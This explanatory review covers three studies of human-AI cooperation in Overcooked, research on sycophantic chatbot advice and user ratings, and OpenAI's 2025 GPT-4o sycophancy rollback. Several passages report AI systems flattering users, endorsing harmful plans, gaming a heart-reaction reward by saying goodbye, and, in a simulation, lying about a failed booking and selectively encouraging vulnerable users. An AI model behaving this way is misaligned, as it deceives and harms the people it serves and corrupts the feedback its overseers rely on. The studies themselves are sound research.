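Biswas and colleagues look for cooperation in the record by describing each action by what must be true before it and what it changes. For example, cook A might leave an onion on the central counter, and cook B might then use it.

| Action | What must be true first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| A puts down an onion | A is holding an onion and the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter |
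| B picks up the onion | The onion is on the counter and B's hands are empty | B is holding the onion |
| B adds it to the pot | B is holding the onion and the pot has room | The onion is in the pot |

By putting an onion on the counter, A supplies what B needs for B's next action. The researchers call such a pair of actions an interdependence. It is constructive if the object also contributes to the goal, so the onion has to end up in a soup that the cooks serve, and if the object does not return to a cook who has already held it. The exchange therefore does not count if B later gives the same raw onion back to A, or had already held it before A put it down.

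A's move gives B a chance to cooperate, but if B walks past the onion and fetches another from the dispenser, there is no interdependence. The soup may still be ready on time, so the reward may not reflect the missed cooperation.

The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play 60-second rounds with the agents. The table shows the average number of constructive interdependences per round and the share of the human players' openings that each agent ignored.

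| Agent | Constructive, cooperation optional | Constructive, cooperation required | Ignored, cooperation optional | Ignored, cooperation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 1.9 | 11.4 | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 0.9 | 8.7 | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 1.4 | 12.1 | 81% | 41% |
| FCP | 1.0 | 7.1 | 98% | 37% |

Teams with more constructive interdependences earned more reward in the required kitchen (a correlation of 0.81), but the correlation was only 0.19 in the optional kitchen. In the optional kitchen, COLE and its human partners passed each other far fewer things than in the required kitchen but earned more, averaging 76 points compared with 57.

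The strong correlation in the required kitchen follows largely from its design. Every soup needs three onions and a dish, all of which have to cross the counter, and a soup is worth 20 points in the usual version of the game. There should therefore be about four constructive interdependences for every 20 points, and the averages for all four agents are very close to this. The number of interdependences and the reward are nearly the same measurement in this kitchen. Reward can't stand in for cooperation in the optional kitchen, which is the better test of whether it can.

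### What the cooks thought of their partners

After each round, players rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5. In the optional kitchen, the average was 3.33 for "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" and 3.31 for "My partner attempted to work with me". Both were significantly above the neutral midpoint of 3, although the agents had ignored 70% to 98% of the players' attempts to start cooperating. Biswas and colleagues conclude that players' impressions are not enough to show that a team cooperated.

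The mismatch is smaller than it first appears. An average of 3.3 is closer to "neutral" than to "agree", and all six statements were favourable, so a slight tendency to agree with any statement could have produced that average. Players also differed widely in their answers. The reported test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is large for a five-point scale, so many players must have said that their partner did not respond to them.

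The significance tests are also too generous. They treated 169 ratings as if they came from 169 different people, but each student rated several rounds, and some people habitually give higher ratings than others. If each person gives *m* ratings and any two of them correlate at *r*, the variance of the average is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 31 students in the final study, *m* is about 5.5. If *r* were 0.3, the variance would be 2.3 times as large and the standard error about 1.5 times as large. The test statistic would fall from 3.04 to about 2.0 for responsiveness and from 2.80 to about 1.8 for the partner's effort, so both would just miss the usual threshold for significance. The true value of *r* may be lower or higher, but the data do not firmly establish that players, on average, thought their partners were cooperating. A safer conclusion is that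 players did not, on average, report the lack of response that the record seems to show.

Among the 24 players whose ratings the researchers could compare, perceived responsiveness was higher in the required kitchen (p = 0.035), where the agents took up about 60% of openings. The ratings therefore changed in the same direction as the agents' moves, which would be unlikely if the ratings had nothing to do with the agents' behaviour.

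A more direct test would check, round by round, whether players gave higher ratings after the agent had used more of what they offered. Biswas and colleagues designed the questionnaire partly to find out whether the two measures agree, but they report only averages. Players could be too generous overall and still be good at telling a responsive partner from an unresponsive one.

### The log or the player as judge

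The case for relying on the log, which records every player's moves, is that players have a limited view. A cook with 60 seconds to make soup can't watch her partner the whole time, and she may not notice that an onion she left on the counter is still there. She may also credit her partner for a good result that was mostly her own work. With the log, researchers can apply the same definition to every team.

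But that definition has gaps. Biswas and colleagues count any action as an opening if the partner could use its result. A player who puts down an onion to free her hands for a dish isn't inviting her partner to use it, yet an agent that leaves the onion there still appears to have ignored her. The researchers acknowledge that some players preferred to work independently. An agent that left those players alone may have been doing what they wanted.

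Their measure also omits what they call pooled interdependence, in which people contribute to a shared goal by working separately. If two cooks each take charge of one pot and keep out of each other's way, they have divided the work sensibly and may be constantly adjusting to each other. But because they hand nothing over, their constructive interdependence is zero. A player whose partner worked this way could still truthfully say that it had worked with her.

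The researchers also paired each agent with a scripted cook, rather than a person, that kept putting onions on the central counter for its partner to use. Because they had written the script, they knew what the onions were for. COLE ignored 89% of these openings and MEP 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and earned no reward. Ambiguous moves and players who wanted to be left alone therefore can't fully explain the agents' poor response to people.

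The log is therefore better evidence of whether an agent uses what its partner provides, but only the player can say whether she was offering the onion or whether the agent's behaviour was irritating. The statement about responsiveness mixes these questions, since it refers to "my attempts" and a player who made no attempts still has to choose a number. The researchers could have worked around this by comparing ratings with the log only for rounds in which players agreed with another statement in the questionnaire, "I attempted to work with my partner to deliver the soups". Future experiments could also borrow the button from the Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues and let players mark an offer or a refusal when it happens.

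Agreement between ratings and scores also does not show that the ratings measure cooperation. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play Overcooked with six agents, and the agent that earned the most reward also received the highest ratings for adapting to the player and the lowest for frustration and getting in the way. One of their two kitchens was Counter Circuit, where Biswas and colleagues had found that reward was a poor indicator of constructive interdependence. The players may have recognised an adaptable partner, or they may have rated it highly because they enjoyed serving more soup.

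*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho et al., 2025) also found some agreement between ratings and reward. Agents that had practised in many different kitchens earned more reward with people than those that had practised with many different simulated partners, and players rated them as more cooperative than every other type in the study. In both experiments, the ratings would be more informative about cooperation if the researchers had also counted how often the agents made use of the players' actions.

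Ratings of a partner can also depend on the player's own role. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) describes an Overcooked agent with settings that encourage or discourage it from putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it. Players found the agent more effective and more enjoyable when they could control these settings. Choosing settings that suited them may have improved the teamwork, but people may also think more highly of a partner that does what they tell it. If so, an agent that obeys every instruction would seem cooperative even if it never noticed that its partner needed help.

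Biswas and colleagues have begun to use their measure for training. They added constructive interdependence to the reward of three of the agents, with a weight of 0.3. The agents learned to produce more of it and earned about as much from soup as before. This is encouraging, but people might not find the retrained agents better partners. An agent could raise its count by handing over onions that the other cook would rather have fetched herself, and each onion would count as constructive if it ended up in a soup. Ratings from people who had played with the retrained agents would help show whether this was happening, but the researchers have not yet reported any.

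## User ratings of AI advice that flatters

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister can only say whether she liked the advice and trusts the chatbot. Unlike a Hanabi player, she has no score to check the advice against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with the advice's effect on how people saw their own conflicts.

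Social sycophancy occurs when a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" that she did what was right for her.

### How often models endorse what users did

The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Its users had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong.

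For the advice requests and harmful actions, GPT-4o sorted the replies by whether they endorsed what the user had done or planned:

endorsement rate = explicit endorsements / (explicit endorsements + explicit refusals to endorse)

Cheng and colleagues report that the rate at which models endorsed users' actions was 49 percentage points higher than the rate for people. For the advice requests, counts in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) give an average endorsement rate of 87% for the models and 39% for human advisers. The models also sided with 51% of the posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

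The rates leave out replies that took no explicit position, which made up 57% to 86% of replies to the advice requests, depending on the model. When the researchers counted every reply, nine of the 11 models still explicitly endorsed actions more often than people did. The comparison also depends on the choice of human baseline. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, the researchers accept that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and these roles call for different amounts of agreement.

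### A written scenario and a live chat

In the first experiment, 804 Americans imagined themselves in one of four situations from the Reddit forum. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The forum had condemned the poster in all four cases, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten one that made the forum's argument.

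In the live experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They instructed both to be polite and empathic.

Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the replies and how likely they were to use the AI again for similar questions. They also completed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which has two parts:

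- performance trust: the AI is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous;
- moral trust: the AI is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, has integrity and has goodwill.

The moral part measures beneficence to some extent, because goodwill and consideration are about meaning well, but none of its items covers whether the advice did any good. It also combines goodwill with honesty. A flatterer might seem kind but not truthful, and a single average would hide that difference.

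The table shows how the flattering AI's results differed from the disapproving AI's.

| Measure | Written scenario | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Conviction of being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

These percentages depend partly on how the researchers numbered the scales. In the live chat, conviction rose by 1.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 25% of the other group's average. If the same scale had run from 0 to 6, the increase would have been 33%. The flattering AI scored about half a point higher on quality and on both kinds of trust, while willingness to repair fell by about half a point.

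A company that chose between these two AIs by user ratings would pick the one that left people surer of themselves and less inclined to make amends. The ratings may partly reflect outcome favourability, since the flattering AI sides with the user. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could make models more flattering. The same concern arose over the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

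The 2026 article adds an experiment in which 801 people read the replies to the written scenarios, believing that either a person or an AI had written them. They trusted the writer more when they believed it was a person, but flattery influenced their judgment of the conflict about equally either way.

### What willingness to repair measures

Participants rated three statements about repair: that they should apologise, do something to make the situation better, and change something about themselves. These statements measure how obliged people feel more than what they plan to do, and someone who has just become surer of being right will naturally feel less obliged. The researchers did not check whether anyone went on to apologise.

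Participants in the written scenarios also wrote messages to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Writing an apology is closer to behaviour than answering a survey question, but the recipient was imaginary, and the instructions told participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong.

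More apologies are not always better. The live experiment deliberately used conflicts in which either side might have a case, so some participants may not have owed an apology. To judge whether the advice was beneficent, researchers would also need to hear from the other person in each conflict, who took no part in the study.

### Flattery that seems objective

Some participants praised the flattering AI as "fair" or "objective". In the 2025 version of the study, 7% of participants' written comments described the flattering AI as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disapproving AI. The difference was not statistically significant. Stanford University (2026) took the similar rates to suggest that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable.

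The comments are weak evidence for that conclusion. They were answers to an open question about participants' impressions, and fewer than one in ten mentioned objectivity. Cheng and colleagues describe the analysis as limited and exploratory. Neither AI was objective, since one had instructions to approve and the other to condemn. Similar rates therefore don't show that people confused a biased AI with an unbiased one.

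*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found a much larger difference in perceived bias. People viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If users notice bias against them but not bias in their favour, a chatbot that favours everybody will score well on a survey that asks whether it is biased.

As with chatbots that adapt to a user's politics, researchers can detect this bias by comparing the replies each side receives. Naveed and Fain (2026) did this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using 1,591 conflicts from the Reddit forum, each told from both sides. GPT-5.4-mini cleared both parties in 25% of the pairs with no special instructions and in 63% when instructed to flatter strongly. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, so the ideal rate may not be zero, but that can't explain the increase, since only the instructions changed.

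Flattery may also be more persuasive when people consider the adviser objective. In the experiment with supposed human and AI advisers, flattery had a larger effect on participants who considered their adviser more objective. The researchers did not assign these perceptions at random, so other differences between the participants could explain the result.

### Agreement compared with disapproval

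The main weakness of the live experiment is that its comparison AI had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified. The one-point gap in conviction could come from flattery raising it, disapproval lowering it, or both. Similarly, the gap in ratings could mean that people enjoyed the flattery, or that they marked down an AI that condemned them whatever they had done, in which case its lower quality score was partly deserved.

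Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They explain that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a flattering AI or a neutral one, whose replies went through a second step that removed validating language. Participants rated the flattering AI 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on validation and recognition of their strengths. Their ratings of practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly between the two AIs. People can apparently distinguish comfort from useful advice when a questionnaire asks about them separately.

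People also preferred flattery when they could choose between AIs. After short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, 55% of 500 participants most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. So users seem to like flattery itself, not only the absence of criticism.

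The evidence that flattery distorts judgment is weaker when the comparison is a neutral conversation. In another experiment by the same team, with 1,099 people, talking to the flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral conversation did. The experiment measured blame and perspective-taking rather than conviction and willingness to repair, so it is not a failed replication. But the result raises the possibility that the disapproving AI caused much of the original effect.

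The team also followed people for three weeks. Users of the flattering AI consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral AI did, but ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but the AI with the higher ratings again had the worse result on a measure of its effects.

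### Flattery compared with an ordinary chatbot

Most users talk to a model with its default behaviour, which leans towards approval. Naveed and Fain compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three versions, instructed respectively to put accuracy first, to flatter mildly and to flatter strongly. In one study, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions.

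| Version | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 3.76 | 3.73 | 82% |
| Default | 4.41 | 4.26 | 60% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The version that flattered strongly got only 9% right on this test, yet its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the default model, which already agreed with users often.

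The participants were discussing matters of opinion, so they had no chance to see these factual errors. The instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it.

In a second study, 198 people each used one of the versions for feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. But the confidence intervals include differences of about 0.15 points in either direction on a five-point scale. That is half the average improvement of 0.30, so a useful advantage for one version could have gone undetected.

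*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used a task with a correct answer, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. The default model hindered discovery and inflated people's confidence about as much as a model instructed to flatter. In that task, at least, greater confidence did not indicate that the AI had helped.

### Flattery that users notice

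Some flattery lowers ratings. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed 1,003 people conflicts paired with AI replies that ranged from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and lower for flattering ones.

The studies tested different kinds of flattery, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that flattery increases trust. The most extreme replies in Yu and Rau's study glorified the user, and participants read a series of replies, which may have made the excess easier to spot. The flattering AI in Cheng and colleagues' work was polite and gave reasons. According to Stanford University, the AIs rarely told users outright that they were "right" and tended to use seemingly neutral, academic language.

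Yu and Rau also developed a six-item questionnaire for perceived sycophancy. Its Cronbach's alpha was 0.94, and average scores rose as the replies became more flattering. One item is "The AI's response aligned with my point of view", which a user could truthfully endorse after an honest AI agreed with her for good reasons. Another item is about whether the AI would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong, which she would have to guess because she has seen only its reply to her own account.

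### Telling users about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether ratings change once people know about sycophancy. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with a flattering AI set up as in the original live chat. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

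The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings slightly reduced trust, perceived objectivity and the intention to return, but neither significantly changed conviction or willingness to repair. The table compares the warnings' effects with those of flattery in the original live chat. All figures are in standard deviations, and those for the original experiment are estimated from its published confidence intervals.

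| Measure | Flattering rather than disapproving AI | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Intention to return | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Conviction of being right | +0.63 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The warnings may have had a small effect on conviction. The confidence intervals include reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that the researchers chose in advance as the smallest effect of interest. But even a reduction of 0.2 would cancel only about a third of the original increase in conviction, and the best estimates are closer to an eighth. By contrast, the warnings cancelled about 60% or more of the increase in moral trust. The comparison is rough because it combines two experiments,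 and the first compared flattery with disapproval.

The warnings did not reduce participants' sense that the chatbot understood and cared for them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through that feeling. If so, a warning may lower trust ratings but leave users almost as likely to end the chat convinced that they were right.

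## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on thumbs ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs ratings. The update unintentionally made the model sycophantic, so OpenAI withdrew it within days. In most of the experiments on flattery, by contrast, researchers had told the chatbots to flatter people.

### Five days in April

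OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. According to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

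By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The restored version was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

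OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to the next. The update also added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

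It is unclear whether OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was new. In its first account, OpenAI describes them as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in its second it calls them an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had used the ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI's accounts could both be accurate if it had previously used the ratings differently, such as to choose good replies for a model to imitate.

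### How one reward signal can outweigh another

OpenAI trains a chatbot by starting with a model that has learned from a large body of text, training it to imitate good replies, and then using reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Some signals typically come from preference models.

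OpenAI has not published its formula, but it says that the relative weights of the signals shape the result. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total reward = *w*₁ × signal 1 + *w*₂ × signal 2 + …

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT what it thinks of her plan to spend her savings on opening a café. One candidate response points out that she has not budgeted for rent, and the other calls her plan brave and brilliant. The candid response scores higher than the flattering one on the primary signal but lower on the thumbs signal.

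| | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights of 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The candid response scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one on the primary signal and 0.6 lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering response gets the higher combined score when 0.6*w* > 0.3(1 − *w*), or when *w* is more than one third. This happens even though the candid response's lead on the primary signal hasn't changed. Training repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so even a small lead in the combined score can make the model flatter users regularly.

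The example also shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose OpenAI had added two new signals that each scored the flattering response 0.6 higher than the candid one, and gave each signal a weight of 0.2. With either signal alone, the candid response would stay ahead, but with both, their combined weight of 0.4 would put the flattering response ahead. This resembles OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually but the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The comparison is loose because not all of the changes were reward signals.

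### What the checks before release found

OpenAI checked the update in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | generally good |
| Safety tests | mostly harm that a malicious user could do with the model | no test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | users seemed to like it |
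| Expert testers | the feel of the model in conversation | some thought it slightly "off" |

OpenAI had to decide whether to delay the update because of a few testers' impressions, even though it had done well on every quantitative measure. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, and they describe a sharper disagreement than OpenAI does. In the trial, people preferred this version's replies to the other candidates' and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing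 and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If the employees are right, people at OpenAI had correctly identified the problem before release, and the company gave their objection less weight than the trial results.

The testers were at a disadvantage because they had no measurement to support them. The user trial counted thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so it was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. One would expect good ratings whether the replies had become more useful or only more agreeable. The trial's other figures had a similar weakness, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were also more willing to return to an AI that flattered them.

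Trial users liked a model that the public then ridiculed. A compliment can be pleasant in one reply but seem absurd by the tenth, or when thousands of people post the compliments they received on social media. Complaints on social media are also self-selected, so they don't establish that most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users disliked the update.

### When a rating becomes a target

Thumbs ratings do contain information. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a rating that is a good indicator when a company only observes it can become a poor one once the company trains a model to raise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

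Suppose, to take another invented case, that a reply's rating is the sum of its usefulness and its agreeableness. Across ordinary replies the two vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The correlation between rating and usefulness is then

2 / √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.97

so the rating looks like an excellent measure of usefulness. Now suppose that training makes replies 3 points more agreeable and 1 point less useful. Ratings rise by 2 points while the replies get worse. The earlier correlation gave no warning because agreeableness had hardly varied until training began to push on it.

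Meta had a similar problem with its own chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to predict which replies would receive a heart reaction, which users gave to about one reply in 1,000. Across ten versions of the chatbot that weren't trained to earn hearts, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate. Hearts also seemed to be a meaningful signal, since people who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

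The team then used the predicted hearts as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They tested three versions on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation had gone well, and the version trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes did so at every turn.

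Hearts did increase, so the model that predicted them had not failed at its task, but the connection between hearts and helpfulness weakened. However, the helpfulness score comes from a model trained on paid annotators' judgments, so its fall does not directly prove that users were worse off.

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that training on thumbs ratings can teach a model to lie to users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small Meta model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, which the user could not see, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking.

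In another task, simulated users told the model about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of the users would reward the model for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change.

Other language models played the users, so the experiments cannot show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to a harmful reply. They do show a weakness in trials like OpenAI's, which is that the average rating goes up if a model gives bad advice to the few people who will approve of it.

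### Sycophancy in later models

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, to give more weight to expert testers, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored responses for sycophancy and made the score part of the reward in training. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) had proposed a similar method with an adjustable weight. In the café example, suppose the flattering response scores 0.5 for sycophancy and the candid one scores 0. Subtracting 0.2 times the sycophancy score lowers the flattering response from 0.66 to 0.56, and the candid response wins again with 0.60.

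On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are large improvements, but a sycophancy score can become less reliable once a model is trained to improve it. OpenAI does not say whether it graded the final test in the same way as the training responses. If it did, the model may partly have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects.

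Many people, however, complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The evidence from 2026 on whether models are becoming less sycophantic is mixed. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more prone to discouraging or moralising replies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found no steady progress in Google's Gemini models. Their average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested gave users more reasons for their view than against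 it, and models released since 2024 showed no significant trend. A Stanford University study, described by Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, found that agreeing with users is one of three known weaknesses of language models that have grown worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models it introduced to ChatGPT in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy, but it describes a case in which tests and live trials disagreed. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies among real users. It released the model and said it would investigate. The live evidence suited the question better than it had in April 2025, because it measured the model's behavior rather than users' approval.

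### How much the thumbs signal contributed

OpenAI says that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that the other changes may have played a part. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account. They report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

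If the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was already too flattering, and OpenAI started training on thumbs ratings only with the next update, then something other than those ratings first made the model sycophantic.

To find where sycophancy originates, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Models that had been trained to imitate good replies, but not yet trained on preferences, already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning while another showed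 no clear trend.

These results make it unlikely that feedback is the only source of sycophancy in chatbots, but the thumbs signal may still have contributed to it in the April update. Yang and colleagues studied models trained on prepared sets of preferences, not on clicks from millions of users. They also asked where a model's usual level of sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI had to explain a sudden jump between two versions of the same model. The usual level could come from the early stages of training and the jump from the thumbs signal. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the April update again without that signal and compare the two versions. Its public accounts don't include such a comparison or give the weights it used.

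## Thumbs ratings and product reviews as records of benefit and fairness

A company can read thumbs ratings as a record of which conversations helped people, instead of using them to train a model. Written product reviews are a similar record that anyone can read. Both come from people using real products for their own purposes, unlike most of the answers that researchers collect in experiments.

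*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude with signs in the conversations that Claude might be harming the user.

### Disempowerment potential

They looked for one kind of harm, disempowerment. By their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. This is only one way an AI system can fail at beneficence. For example, a user who loses money on a risk she understood and chose to take is worse off but not disempowered.

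A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation with this potential may still have been harmless. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. This control does the patient no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

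They graded each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The upper two grades, which count as flagged in what follows, look like this:

| What could be distorted | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or makes information up |
| Value judgements | The user regularly lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to Claude |
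| Actions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

So that researchers did not have to read private conversations, a small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. In flagged conversations, Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

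More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The first model also wrongly removed about one in ten of the conversations that mattered. Sharma and colleagues accept that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

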